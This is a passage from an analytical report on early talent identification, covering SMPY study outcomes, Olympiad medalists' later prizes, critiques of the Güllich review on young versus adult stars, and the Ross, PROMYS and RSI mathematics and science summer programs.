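This comparison is rougher than the one by quarters. The cohorts grew up in different places and up to a decade apart, and the most select one was 79 percent male, compared with 61 percent for the first. The gradient still appears when men and women are counted separately. Among women, the share with tenure at a research university rose from 1.3 to 2.5 to 12.7 percent, though the last figure represents only nine women.

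SMPY's *Principal Publications on Key Topics* (2022) lists the papers on this question under the heading "Ability Threshold Hypothesis: Falsified". That seems right for the range the SAT could measure at 13. It is harder to say whether ability keeps mattering beyond the 1-in-10,000 level, because scores there approach the test's maximum. Kell and colleagues found that the 21 people who went on to advanced degrees in physics or astronomy had averaged 740 out of 800 in mathematics before they were 13, and some of them could presumably have answered harder questions.

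The gradient is also not a good guide to individuals. In SMPY's 20-year follow-ups, 30 percent of pupils who had scored at least 500 had doctorates, compared with 50 percent of those who had scored at least 700. That difference is large for a program choosing a hundred pupils, but it gives a parent little basis for predicting whether one child will earn a doctorate.

### Scores, interests and the choice of field

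A pupil's total score helps predict how much they will achieve, and the balance between their mathematics and verbal reasoning scores helps predict in which field. Suppose one 12-year-old scores 740 in mathematics and 500 in verbal reasoning, and another scores 560 and 680. Both qualify for the third cohort, but the first is more likely to become an engineer and the second a novelist or historian.

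Kell and colleagues plotted each participant's mathematical and verbal reasoning scores separately against their later advanced degrees, occupations and creative work. In all three plots, people in science and technology tended to have mathematics as their stronger score, while people in the humanities tended to have verbal reasoning. Lawyers fell in between. For 94 percent of the participants, even the weaker score was in the top 1 percent, so few of them can have avoided a subject because they were bad at it. Makel and colleagues found the same pattern in the Duke sample.

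When the third cohort was surveyed in their mid-30s, 19 percent of those who had qualified in mathematics had a patent, compared with 14.5 percent of the whole cohort. This implies that only about 8 percent of those who had qualified on their verbal score alone had one. A search for technical talent that accepted either score would therefore find many people who were just as exceptional but less likely to do technical work.

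Interests improve on predictions made from test scores alone. Lubinski and Benbow describe a combination they consider especially promising for science: strong mathematical and spatial ability, an interest in investigating how things work, and a tendency to value knowledge for its own sake. They explain why interests matter using the theory of work adjustment, a model from career counseling. It holds that people stay in a field if they do the work well enough that others want to keep them and get enough of what they want from it to choose to stay. A gifted mathematician who finds mathematics dull can do the work well but will probably leave.

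SMPY measured some of these preferences at 13, with questionnaires about occupations and values. In a 10-year study, Achter and colleagues (1999) found that adding the answers to measures of ability improved predictions of what gifted pupils would study. Bernstein, Lubinski and Benbow (2019) used abilities, interests and values measured at 13 to predict different kinds of eminence 35 years later.

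These are tendencies with a great deal of overlap. Even in the SMPY study that added spatial tests, the scores accounted for less than 20 percent of the variation in the kind of creative work people did. The rest came from interests, opportunities, accidents and whatever else the tests did not measure.

### Men's and women's priorities

The midlife survey of the 1970s cohorts found that although men and women had earned similar degrees, their careers differed greatly. Men more often worked as chief executives or in science and information technology. Women more often taught in schools, worked in health care jobs below the doctoral level, or stayed at home. Men and women were about equally common in finance, medicine and law.

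In the first cohort, the median income was $140,000 for men and $80,000 for women. Fewer women worked full time, but this explains only a small part of the gap, since the medians among full-time workers were $150,000 for men and $101,000 for women.

Lubinski, Benbow and Kell put more weight on what the participants wanted. Over the previous 15 years, men had averaged 51 hours a week on work and career development, and women 40. Asked about their ideal job, 30 percent of women and 7 percent of men said they would be unwilling to work even 40 hours a week. Men valued earning a lot and making an impact more than women did, while women placed more value on part-time work, community and time for close relationships.

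Men and women were about equally satisfied with their careers and their lives. When asked what made life worth living, 60 percent of the men and 69 percent of the women in the first cohort mentioned family, while only 12 percent of the men and 14 percent of the women mentioned work.

The researchers interpret these results as different choices about how to live. That may be largely true, but they surveyed people at around 50, so it is unclear whether people's preferences had shaped their careers or developed from them. A woman who had cut her hours to raise children might have come to value part-time work as a result, and a man who had spent 25 years in a demanding job might have come to value that kind of work. These women were also among the first to start work when many professions were opening to women.

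The gap between men's and women's working hours was smaller in the third cohort, whose members were about five years younger than those of the second and grew up when women had more options. In their mid-30s, the men worked 48 hours a week and the women 46, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Prediction and cause

These results could support the prediction that high scorers will often do impressive work, or the causal claim that finding and helping them leads them to do more of it. The weaknesses in SMPY's evidence affect the prediction and the causal claim differently.

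Because SMPY also helped the pupils it identified, its career figures mix the effects of the program with those of selection. This is mainly a problem for causal claims, since the figures include no comparison group of equally able pupils who got no special help from anyone. SMPY's studies of particular kinds of help are a separate matter.

How well early test scores predict later outcomes does not seem to depend much on the help pupils received. Lubinski and colleagues compare three studies of pupils in roughly the top 1 percent. Project Talent, which began in 1960, surveyed American high-school students but did not run courses for them.

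| Study | Began | Men with doctorates | Women with doctorates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terman's study | 1920s | 27% | 4% |
| Project Talent | 1960 | 30% | 5% |
| SMPY, first two cohorts | 1970s | 28% | 24% |

The rates for men are nearly the same. Doctorates became more common over this period, so the comparison cannot rule out differences between the programs, but a high score predicted a doctorate even without Stanley's help. Girls who scored in the top 1 percent in 1960 rarely earned doctorates, while about a quarter of those in the 1970s did, which shows that a score's predictive value also depends on which careers are open to the person who earned it.

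Family background also weakens the causal claim. Parents who enter a 12-year-old for a college test probably have more money and education than most, and their children would have had advantages whatever they scored. Comparing quarters of the top 1 percent partly controls for this, since all of those pupils came through similar searches, but the most advantaged families may also have produced the highest scores.

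Family background affects how well SMPY's results predict those of other programs. Organizers who recruit from the same kinds of families can reasonably expect similar results, but those who recruit poorer pupils with the same scores cannot assume that as many will finish a doctorate, at least without financial help. SMPY's results are also hard to generalize because its pupils volunteered. A commenter on Gelman's post suggested that if SMPY had tested every mathematically precocious child in the country, the 4.1 percent with tenure might have been 1.5 percent or 6 percent. The true figure is unknown because nobody followed the pupils who stayed away.

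Comparisons with the general population exaggerate how unusual the participants were, but they don't affect the hit rate. About half of the third cohort earned doctorates, whichever baseline is used. The claim that this was 50 times the normal rate assumes a normal rate of 1 percent. Using SMPY's later figure of just under 2 percent, it was less than 30 times. The comparison with graduate students is more demanding, but it cannot show what SMPY added either, because the two groups differed in their interests and education as well as in how SMPY found them.

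Changes in test preparation more directly threaten the SAT's ability to predict careers. Gelman recalls that in the 1970s pupils took the SAT without years of practice tests. If many of today's high scorers have had coaching, the same score may be a weaker sign of ability now. It could also be a sign of parents who will keep pushing their child, which might help the child's career. Only a follow-up of recent test-takers could show whether scores still predict careers as well as they did.

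Outsiders also have few ways to check the results. SMPY's directors wrote or co-wrote nearly all the main follow-ups, including the Duke study, and the team has not released the data from its latest midlife survey because readers might identify participants.

Benbow and Lubinski (2026) told members of the 1970s cohorts in *Study Updates* that the next survey will launch in January 2027. The first cohort will then be about 67 on average and the second about 62, so the answers should cover most of the members' working lives.

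## How many future leaders early selection finds, and how many it misses

SMPY started with a test and followed the high scorers forward, so its records show what share of them became successful. But the records show little about how many successful adults would have scored too low to get into the study. To find out, researchers have to start with successful adults and look back at what they did as teenagers.

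### Olympiad medalists and science prizes

The best evidence of this kind concerns the International Science Olympiads in mathematics, physics, chemistry, informatics and biology, where about 1,000 pupils a year win medals. *Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2025) reports that these medalists go on to win 10 percent of the world's most prestigious science prizes. About 3 in 100 gold medalists at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) later win a major prize, 60 times the rate among MIT alumni.

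About 130 million people are born each year, so the medalists are fewer than 1 in 100,000 of people their age. Ten percent of the prizes is a very large share for such a small group. But a funder who supported only Olympiad medalists would miss the winners of the other 90 percent, and about 97 of every 100 IMO gold medalists would never win a major prize.

A draft from the previous year has lower figures and more detail. Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang (2024) chose 126 awards by Wikipedia page views and checked the winners from 2010 to 2023 against a list of 37,244 Olympiad participants. These participants had won 107 of 2,124 prizes, or 5 percent, and about 1 in 56 IMO gold medalists had won one. The later version refers to the "most prestigious" prizes, so a narrower list may explain why the figures rose.

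Both versions probably understate how many future prize winners the Olympiads reach today, because many of the winners counted as missed never had a chance to enter one. A physicist who won a prize in 2010 at 65 was 18 in 1963, four years before the first physics Olympiad. The United States joined the IMO in 1974 and China in 1985. The share should be higher among winners born since 1980, but most people born since then have not yet reached the age at which scientists usually win major prizes.

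The comparison makes universities look slightly worse than they should, because the draft's university figures include students who enrolled as late as 2009, while its Olympiad figures stop at 2003. The later students had little time to win anything by 2023. But they account for only about a fifth of the enrollment years, so they cannot explain a 20-fold or 60-fold gap.

Prize counts differ greatly by subject. In the draft, IMO participants won 82 percent of the prizes that went to Olympiad participants, including 11 prizes outside mathematics. Informatics participants won 10 prizes, physics participants 9, chemistry participants 1 and biology participants none. Doctorates were spread more evenly. Among the top 100 scorers in each Olympiad held in 2000, 65 percent of those in mathematics had earned doctorates, compared with 66 percent in physics and chemistry, 48 percent in biology and 46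 percent in informatics. So the chemistry Olympiad is about as good as the IMO at finding future scientists, but has produced almost no prize winners.

One possible reason is that mathematics contests select their winners from a larger pool of entrants. Another is that their problems may be closer to research. Age also matters, because the biology Olympiad began in 1990 and its first contestants were only about 50 in 2023, while the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, goes only to people of 40 or younger. But age can't be the whole explanation, since the informatics Olympiad is just one year older than the biology one.

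The IMO figures also show what happens when a selector raises the bar. The contest awards gold, silver and bronze medals in a ratio of about 1 to 2 to 3. For 6,000 medalists, the draft's rates imply roughly these numbers:

| Best medal | People | Chance of a major prize | Expected prize winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1,000 | 1 in 56 | 18 |
| Silver | 2,000 | 1 in 150 | 13 |
| Bronze | 3,000 | 1 in 410 | 7 |

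A funder who supported only the gold medalists would have the highest hit rate but would miss more than half of the medalists who later won prizes.

### What IMO scores predict

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who competed at the IMO between 1981 and 2000. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and the average score was 16 out of 42. They recorded which contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics, how much each had published by 2015, and who had won the field's main honors. They then estimated how these outcomes differed with each extra point, controlling for the contestant's country and year.

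| Outcome | Share of all contestants | Change with each extra point |
|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in mathematics | 22% | 1 percentage point higher |
| Talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians | 1% | 0.1 percentage points higher |
| Fields Medal | 0.2% | 0.03 percentage points higher |
| Mathematics publications | – | 2.6% more |
| Citations of those publications | – | 4.3% more |

A contestant who scored 26 was about 10 percentage points more likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than one from the same country who scored 16. Points on the two hardest problems were more predictive than points on the other four. Like the gradient within SMPY's top 1 percent, this is evidence against the threshold hypothesis.

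Agarwal and Gaule compared 145 IMO gold medalists who had mathematics doctorates with 9,049 people who earned theirs at the ten highest-ranked universities. The gold medalists published more and were 50 times as likely to win the Fields Medal. That multiple is rough, because fewer than ten of the 4,710 contestants won the Fields Medal. The medal's age limit also favors people who started early.

### Whether the medal itself helps

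These correlations might exaggerate how well the IMO measures ability. A medal could help a career directly, by giving a teenager confidence or a better chance at a good university. If so, medalists would do better than equally able people without medals, and the award itself would explain part of the correlations.

Agarwal and Gaule used the medal cutoffs to test whether a better medal itself leads to later success. In 2000, a contestant with 30 points won gold and one with 29 won silver. A one-point difference is weak evidence of a difference in ability, so any jump in later success at the cutoff would probably come from the medal. The cutoffs change every year, and contestants do not know them while they work, so nobody can aim for a score just above the line.

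The Agarwal and Gaule appendix combines the gold, silver and bronze cutoffs. A better medal raised the estimated chance of earning a mathematics doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The estimated effects on publications and citations were also close to zero. A large effect is therefore unlikely, though a small one is possible.

The results for single medals are less useful. Contestants who just made the bronze cutoff were 11 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those who just missed it, with a margin of error of about 10 points. A bronze medal seems unlikely to put people off mathematics, and with this many comparisons, one odd result could easily be chance. The estimate for gold medals and doctorates has a margin of error of about 30 points, which is too wide to be useful.

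Everyone near a cutoff had already trained for the IMO and competed in it, so the test can't show whether the training helped or whether spending a week among other young mathematicians did. Recognition might also matter more to pupils who have had less of it. Agarwal and colleagues cite Diana Moreira's 2019 study of Brazil's mathematics Olympiad for public schools, which found that an honorable mention raised the confidence of the winners and their schoolmates.

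### Contestants from poorer countries

High scorers from poor countries go on to produce less research than equally high scorers from rich countries. Agarwal and Gaule compared contestants who had the same score in the same year. They found that contestants from low-income countries were about 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than those from high-income countries. The contestants from low-income countries also had 34 percent fewer publications and 56 percent fewer citations.

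The last two figures are somewhat too high because the paper reports coefficients from a regression on a logarithmic scale, 0.337 and 0.560, as percentages. The usual conversion gives about 29 and 43 percent, which are still large gaps.

Medalists from low-income countries who did not become mathematicians do not seem to have become researchers in other fields. As a group, medalists from these countries were no more likely than others to hold academic posts outside mathematics, and the study found no clear difference in visible industry jobs. Money and weak local universities are likely reasons fewer of them became mathematicians. But contestants from poorer countries may also have trained harder to reach the same score, or have entered mainly to win a university place, and the study could not separate these explanations.

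Agarwal and Gaule estimate that closing the gap for low- and middle-income countries would raise the publications of all IMO contestants by 10 percent and their citations by 17 percent. The estimate covers only people who reached the IMO. High-income countries had about 15 percent of the world's population but 48 percent of the contestants and 64 percent of the gold medalists. About 90 percent of young people live in developing economies, according to Agarwal's article *The Economics of Talent* (2025) in F&D, the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Many of the most able among them have probably never heard of the IMO.

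A scholarship may therefore do more for a medalist who cannot afford to study abroad than for one who already has a place at Cambridge.

### The two laureates Terman missed

Critics of early selection often bring up Terman's study of high-IQ children. His team tested William Shockley and Luis Alvarez as boys, and neither scored high enough to get in. Shockley shared the 1956 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the transistor, and Alvarez won it in 1968. None of the 1,500 or so children Terman selected won a Nobel Prize.

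The story is a good example of low coverage, but it is weak evidence that IQ scores fail to predict scientific success. Nobel laureates are so rare that a group chosen by even a very good test would probably have included none. Suppose 1 in 500,000 children of that generation would win a Nobel Prize in science, and that the children Terman chose were 50 times as likely as average to do so. Each would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance, so a group of 1,500 would produce 0.15 laureates on average, and none about six times in seven.

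Terman's test may have missed some future physicists because it relied heavily on verbal reasoning, which was a poor way to identify them. But a broader test with the same cutoff would still have excluded other children just below it, some of whom would also have done important work.

### Why even a perfect test misses most top performers

The number of people a program selects limits its coverage, the share of future leaders it finds, however accurate its test is. Suppose a test selects the top 1 percent of 10,000 pupils, or 100 people. Thirty years later, the top 5 percent of earners in the same group are 500 people. Even if all 100 selected pupils are among them, a hit rate of 100 percent, coverage is only 20 percent because the program did not select the other 400.

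Real tests are far from perfect. If 15 of the 100 people selected became top earners, that would be three times the average rate, and the test would be quite useful. But it would have identified only 15 of the 500 top earners, or 3 percent.

Some of the misses occur because the students with the highest mathematics scores need not become the best researchers. *Why the tails come apart* points out that the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves were not the best players of their time. A fast serve helps, but so do footwork, judgment and stamina, and few people are exceptional in all of them. Success in research should likewise depend on more than what a mathematics test measures.

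### Young stars and adult stars

The most prominent recent critique of early selection is *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). It reviewed 19 datasets covering 34,839 top adult performers, including Olympic athletes, chess players, composers and Nobel laureates, and concluded that exceptional young people and exceptional adults are "largely two discrete populations".

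The best data come from sport. Of athletes who compete internationally as juniors, 82 percent never do so as adults. Of those who compete internationally as adults, 72 percent had not done so as juniors. The hit rate is therefore 18 percent and coverage is 28 percent. Güllich and colleagues combine the two into a single measure of overlap:

overlap = P ÷ (1 + P × (1 − R) ÷ R)

Here P is the share of young stars who become adult stars, and R is the share of adult stars who were once young stars. The formula gives the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. With 18 and 28 percent, the result is about 12 percent. Güllich and colleagues report 13 percent, presumably from unrounded figures, and describe the two groups as nearly 90 percent different people. They report similar results for the world's top young and adult chess players, and for the best British school-leavers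 and graduates of elite universities.

A figure of 90 percent does not by itself show that early selection fails, because even the perfect test above would do badly on this measure. Every pupil in the top 1 percent becomes one of the top 5 percent of earners, so P is 100 percent, but those pupils make up only a fifth of the top earners, so R is 20 percent. The overlap is therefore 20 percent, and the two groups could accurately be described as 80 percent different people.

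The computer scientist Alex Dimakis made a related objection in a post later discussed on Andrew Gelman's blog. He called the review's argument a base-rate fallacy. He reasoned that far more young people are outside the elite than in it, so most adult stars will come from outside even if each outsider has very little chance. A hypothetical example that fits the review's percentages starts with 100,000 young athletes, 950 of whom compete internationally as juniors.

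| | Young athletes | Reach senior international level | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior internationals | 950 | 171 | 18% |
| Everyone else | 99,050 | 440 | 0.4% |

The 440 outsiders make up 72 percent of the 611 adult internationals, but a junior international was about 40 times as likely as an outsider to become an adult international. Güllich and colleagues put the advantage at 49 times because they compare odds rather than probabilities. They acknowledge that this advantage is consistent with their other findings, so it is strange that they go on to say early top performance "is not a sensible selection criterion".

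Whether the criterion is sensible depends on the selector's goal. For a camp with 30 places, the hit rate matters most, and the athletics figures strongly support looking at the 950 first. But if AI safety research resembles sport in this respect, most of the field's future leaders will be people whom no program identified at 16, and they will need another route into the field.

In their review, Güllich and colleagues report that the top 1 percent of 12-year-olds in cognitive ability and the top 5 percent of earners in their mid-30s are 99 percent different people. Even if every one of those pupils became a top earner, only 20 percent of the people in the two groups combined would belong to both, and chance alone would produce an overlap of about 0.8 percent. If both groups came from the same population, an overlap that rounds to 1 percent would mean that between 3 and 9 percent of the able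 pupils became top earners. Chance would produce 5 percent, so the rounded result is consistent with a useless test or with a moderately useful one that nearly doubles the chance rate. Salary in the mid-30s is also a poor measure of success for this group, since a brilliant scientist of that age may still be on a postdoctoral salary.

In chess, too, much of the turnover occurs because so few people reach the adult top 10. The review followed 77 players who had ranked in the world's top 10 for under-14s between 2001 and 2006. Only 26 people ranked in the adult top 10 over the nine years it examined, and some of them had turned 14 long before 2001. Most of the 77 therefore could not have ranked in the adult top 10 during those years, however well the junior rankings measured talent.

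### Whether the very best start slowly

Güllich and colleagues also make a bolder claim that base rates do not explain. They say that the most successful adults had done worse when young than those just below them. They compared 508 world-class athletes with 420 who had reached only national class, and 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry with 1,595 nominees who had not won. In both comparisons, the more successful group had started more slowly. The laureates' early papers, for example, had been cited less than the nominees'.

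The top group had also spread their efforts more widely. World-class athletes had played two other sports for an average of nine years while growing up. Nobel laureates had more experience of other sciences, other professions and the arts than winners of national awards, by 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations in each field where the researchers could measure the difference. The researchers suggest variety might help people find the discipline that suits them, make them better learners, or protect them from burnout.

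Critics replied that selection alone could produce the pattern. Suppose that out of 400 people, half were impressive when young and half were impressive as adults, with no connection between the two. That makes 100 people of each type: impressive at both ages, only when young, only as adults, and never. A researcher's records leave out the last type, since nobody kept track of them. Among the remaining 300, everyone who was unimpressive when young was impressive as an adult, compared with only half of those who were impressive when young. Early success then appears to reduce the chance of adult success, even though the two are unrelated.

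This is *collider bias*, a false association between two traits that appears when both affect who gets into the sample. *How to rise to the very top?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, suggested that the review might have this bias and noted that short players do pretty well in the NBA. Height helps in basketball, but a short player has to be exceptionally skilled to get into the league.

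Michel Nivard, a genetics and statistics researcher, illustrated the objection with a simulation. Across his simulated population, people who did well when young tended to do well as adults, but among the elite alone the relationship reversed. He called the negative slope "the mechanical consequence of selection" in remarks quoted in Punditokraterne's Danish blog post *Selektions bias* (2025).

Nivard's simulation proves that the reversal can happen when people enter the elite group through a combination of early and adult performance. If a sample is selected on adult performance alone, the link usually gets weaker without changing direction, because slightly better adults still tend to have been slightly better when they were young. So how strong the criticism is depends on how people got into each of the review's datasets.

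The assumption is plausible for the Nobel comparison. Nominators look at a scientist's whole career, so brilliant early papers can earn a nomination even for someone whose later work was less important. Early success may also keep national-class athletes in their sport, because it brings coaching and funding. Collider bias of this kind is a less convincing explanation in chess, because the review compares players by adult ranking alone. But the chess comparison includes only 15 players who reached the world's top three and 9 who peaked between fourth and tenth. The top group averaged 62 rating points lower at age 14, which could easily be chance with so few players.

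The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* extends the criticism with simulations and long-run data from chess and athletics. It reports that selection alone can make early advantages appear to weaken or reverse, and that the results depend heavily on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite. This is stronger evidence than Nivard's simulation because it includes real careers. It shows that the review's pattern is fragile, but not that every negative link in the review is false.

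Güllich and colleagues anticipated a different statistical objection, restriction of range, which means that differences among elite performers are so small that real relationships become hard to see. *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, an article in the *Journal of Expertise*, warns about this problem in studies of experts. Güllich and colleagues argued that it could make a relationship disappear but could not turn it negative. That is a fair answer to range restriction, but it does not address collider bias, which can turn a relationship negative.

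Even if the negative link is real, it is weaker evidence about selection than it seems. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 young stars and 100,000 other young people, some members of each group later reach the top or the level just below it.

| | Reach the very top | Reach the level just below |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 young stars | 10 | 90 |
| 100,000 others | 50 | 150 |

Former young stars make up 17 percent of those at the very top and 38 percent of those just below, so a study of the adult elite would find that the best had been less impressive when young. But the selector should still choose the young stars, because each had a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the very top, compared with 1 in 2,000 for anyone else.

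Güllich and colleagues recommend looking instead for young people who are above average but not at the top, and who have worked seriously at several disciplines. Nobody has yet tested this by choosing such people and tracking them over time. In the athletics example, they would come from the 99,050 outsiders, who have a 0.4 percent chance of success. If broad interests made an outsider ten times as likely to succeed, that chance would rise to about 4 percent, still less than a quarter of the rate among junior internationals.

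## What happens at Ross, PROMYS and the Research Science Institute, and what their alumni do

A camp that takes pupils away from home for weeks has a much better chance of changing them than a talent search, which can end with a score report. The argument's second premise is that programs add to what able teenagers would have done anyway. Ross and PROMYS spend six weeks on number theory, the study of whole numbers. At the Research Science Institute (RSI), each student spends most of the six weeks on a research project with a working scientist. PROMYS keeps unusually complete records of what its alumni do later, while Ross and RSI mainly publish names and stories.

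### How the Ross Program began

Arnold Ross learned mathematics as a teenager in Odessa, in a small group taught by a professor. He went on to the University of Chicago, where he admired E. H. Moore, a mathematician who taught by asking questions. Both men shaped his later teaching, according to *History*, by Daniel Shapiro, who directed the Ross Program from 2000 to 2018. Ross became head of mathematics at Notre Dame in 1946 and soon started a summer course to show high-school teachers how pupils could discover ideas for themselves.

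Some of the teachers insisted that teenagers could not learn abstract ideas. To prove them wrong, Ross brought several teenagers into his class in 1957 and had the teachers watch. One of the pupils, later a mathematics professor, remembered "a dozen Jewish boys in the middle, surrounded by nuns". Ross greatly enjoyed teaching the pupils, and over the next several years the teachers' side of the program dwindled.

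The Soviet Union launched Sputnik that autumn, and American funding for science education followed. For more than 20 years the National Science Foundation paid for nearly all of Ross's program. Its grants would not cover a second summer for the same student. Ross thought this was a mistake because he wanted beginners to work alongside more advanced students, so he raised money elsewhere for returning students.

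Ross moved the program to Ohio State University in 1964. As he neared retirement, he took it to Chicago, hoping that mathematicians there would carry it on. In 1979, when he was 72, he learned that they planned to teach a standard number theory course without the open-ended problem sets. He restarted his own version at Ohio State at short notice, with a tiny budget and volunteer instructors, and lectured there every summer until he had a stroke at 93.

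Ross left Ohio State after the 2018 session because its counselors could not meet the university's stricter rules on supervising minors. Anyone who copies the format will face the same difficulty, since it puts teenagers in a dormitory with staff who are often only a few years older. In 2026 Ross ran at two colleges, one in Ohio and one in Indiana. The fee was $7,500, with financial aid for students who needed it, according to the Ross Program's *What is the Ross Mathematics Program?* Each site takes about 60 first-year students, nearly all aged 15 to 18. In 2023 Ross accepted about 15 percent of completed applications, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

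### A day of number theory

At PROMYS, everyone attends a number theory lecture from 9:00 to 10:30 each weekday morning. The lecture at Ross lasts about an hour. Afterwards a counselor leads a discussion in a small "family group", and classes take up roughly three hours a day, according to the Ross Program's *Math at Ross*. Students spend most of the remaining time on problem sets, alone or together, with pencil and paper.

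The Ross Program's *Life at Ross* asks students to spend most of their waking hours on mathematics, weekends included, and to put off new films, favorite shows and games until the program ends. Counselors may organize a Frisbee game or a talent show. Parents can visit and take a student out to dinner, but the organizers strongly discourage nights away because they think even a day or two off breaks a student's momentum.

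Students hand written solutions to a counselor, who comments on the ideas, the logic and the writing but gives no grade. Timothy All, a lecturer at the Indiana site, told its host college, Rose-Hulman (2024), that a student who needs a day or two longer than a friend to finish a problem is doing fine.

Number theory suits this way of working because beginners can experiment with it. Glenn Stevens, the director of PROMYS, told Boston University (1999) that it is easy to find statements about numbers that hold up in experiments but that you have no idea how to prove. School mathematics seldom puts pupils in that position, and Stevens complained to the B.U. Bridge (2003), a campus newspaper, that they mostly memorize facts and practice routine drills.

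The Ross problem sets sort their questions into types, including numerical problems, exploration problems and "podasips", short for "prove or disprove and salvage if possible". A podasip gives the student a statement that may be false. If it is, she has to find a counterexample and then look for a similar statement that is true.

For example, a podasip might be the claim that 2ⁿ − 1 is prime whenever n is prime. A first-year student would start by testing small primes. The claim holds for 2, 3, 5 and 7, which give the primes 3, 7, 31 and 127. The next prime, 11, gives 2,047. She divides it by each odd prime in turn, and on the eighth try she finds that 2,047 = 23 × 89, so the claim is false.

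To salvage it, she tries values of n that are not prime. 4 gives 15, 6 gives 63, 8 gives 255 and 9 gives 511, and none of these is prime. She notices that 63 is divisible by 3 and 7, which are 2² − 1 and 2³ − 1, and that 6 is divisible by 2 and 3. Likewise, 511 = 7 × 73 is divisible by 2³ − 1, and 9 is divisible by 3. She conjectures that if a divides n, then 2ᵃ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1.

The proof might take her another evening. If n = ab, she can let x = 2ᵃ, so 2ⁿ − 1 becomes xᵇ − 1. When she multiplies out (x − 1)(xᵇ⁻¹ + … + x + 1), everything cancels except xᵇ − 1, so x − 1 divides xᵇ − 1. If n is composite, she can choose a and b both greater than 1, which makes both factors greater than 1, so 2ⁿ − 1 cannot be prime. The true statement is therefore the converse of the one she started with: if 2ⁿ − 1 is prime, then n is prime.

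If she gets stuck, her counselor won't give her the answer. PROMYS tells its counselors not to, according to Ana Rico Serfaty's *A Journey of Questions*, and Stevens answers questions with more questions. Once she has a proof, a counselor might ask what happens when she replaces the 2 with a 3.

This can make polished teaching less important. Shapiro recalls that Ross's lectures became disjointed and rambling in the 1990s, and that students treated the gaps and errors as more podasips to fix.

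### From student to counselor, and from Ross to PROMYS

Ross invites its best students back as junior counselors and later as counselors. They take advanced courses and spend many hours coaching first-year students, according to Ohio State University's *Celebrating the Legendary Ross Program*. Shapiro was a first-year student in 1966 and a counselor the next summer. Ohio State hired him as an assistant professor in 1974. He taught at Ross every summer from 1985 and later took over as director.

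PROMYS grew out of Ross. Stevens spent five summers at Ross as a student, according to PROMYS's *Glenn Stevens*. In 1989 he founded PROMYS with David Fried, Steve Rosenberg and Marjory Baruch, who had also been through the Ross Program. Ross names PROMYS as the camp most similar to it. PROMYS has about 60 first-year students, 20 returning students and 25 counselors, according to Borderless' directory entry *PROMYS*.

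Returning students at PROMYS take seminars, which in 2026 included graph theory and linear algebra in infinite dimensions. They also work in teams of four on original problems proposed by research mathematicians, and some teams have published their papers. First-year students can try a smaller version of this research, called an exploration lab. Counselors do their own research and teach short courses on topics they choose, including one in 2026 called "Fermat's Last Theorem GONE WRONG". Li-Mei Lim, now the executive director, attended PROMYS as a student and returned as a counselor in college.

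The arrangement supplies both camps with teachers who already know the method, at a fairly low price. The Ross Program's *Working as a Ross Counselor* lists the base salary as $6,500 for six weeks, plus room and board. A site with 12 to 15 counselors spends between $78,000 and $97,500 on their base pay, about a fifth of what 60 full fees would bring in. Ross also hires people who never attended if they have taken a college course in abstract algebra.

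First-year students also see from the counselors what their next few years might look like. A 16-year-old who has never met a mathematician spends six weeks living beside counselors of 20 or 22 who are becoming mathematicians.

### A research project at MIT

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the development of the US nuclear navy, thought American schools gave their best pupils too few chances to excel. In 1983 he and Joann DiGennaro founded the Center for Excellence in Education, which opened RSI the following year. According to the center's *Celebrating 35 Years of Excellence* (2018), RSI by then had more than 1,500 applicants a year for 80 places, or roughly 19 for each place. It now takes 100 students each summer, all in their second-to-last year of high school. Attendance is free, though according to an older MIT News account, students paid for their own travel.

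The first week of the Research Science Institute consists of classes in subjects from biology to the humanities, along with training in how to search the literature, write a scientific paper and give a conference talk. Mentors assign projects at the end of that week, and many students spend the weekend reading journal articles. From the second week to the fifth, students work in a laboratory or with a research group at a university, hospital or company, for what the Center for Excellence in Education calls "business hours plus".

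Four weeks is too short for most teenagers to find a good research question on their own, so a lot depends on the problem the mentor chooses. It has to be open, small enough to finish by August and possible for a beginner to understand in a few days. Every student then writes a paper and gives a talk. A panel of scientists from Boston-area universities and companies picks five papers and five talks for special praise.

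The evening lecturers have included Nobel laureates. An entry in a Research Science Institute (2008) student diary describes putting on a suit to have dinner with that night's lecturer, a computer scientist from Texas. The lecturer, a counselor's father, talked with the students about his field over the meal.

RSI offers students less of a path to return and advance than Ross or PROMYS, since students who have started their last year of high school can no longer apply. But some alumni return as counselors, teaching assistants or lecturers. The Center for Excellence in Education listed seven academic instructors for RSI's 32nd session, four of whom had attended as students.

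### What PROMYS alumni go on to do

PROMYS counts 2,094 students and counselors who attended between 1989 and 2024, many for more than one summer. According to PROMYS's *Alumni Outcomes*, the program knows where 97 percent of its alumni studied after high school and has recent information about the education or careers of around 90 percent.

| Outcome | Share of PROMYS alumni |
|---|---|
| Attended Harvard, MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Yale, Berkeley or Caltech | Over 50% |
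| Majored in mathematics, alone or with another subject | About 60% |
| Went to graduate school | At least 75% |
| Earned a doctorate in any subject | About 50% |
| Work in mathematics | About 33% |
| Work in computing, technology or engineering | About 33% |
| Work in finance or consulting | About 14% |
| Work in other sciences | About 8% |
| Work in medicine | 6% |
| Work in law | 3% |

Some alumni are counted in more than one line of work, and the computing category does not separate AI from other programming and engineering work. The program also counts 205 current professors (about 10 percent of its alumni), 129 of them in mathematics. About 25 percent of alumni have a doctorate in mathematics according to PROMYS's *About Our Alumni*, or 28 percent according to the newer figures.

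These records are far more complete than most. If half of the 90 percent with recent information have doctorates, the share among all alumni must be between 45 and 55 percent, regardless of how many of the other 10 percent have one. SMPY's midlife survey reached only 56 percent of its original 1970s cohorts, so the missing people could change its results much more.

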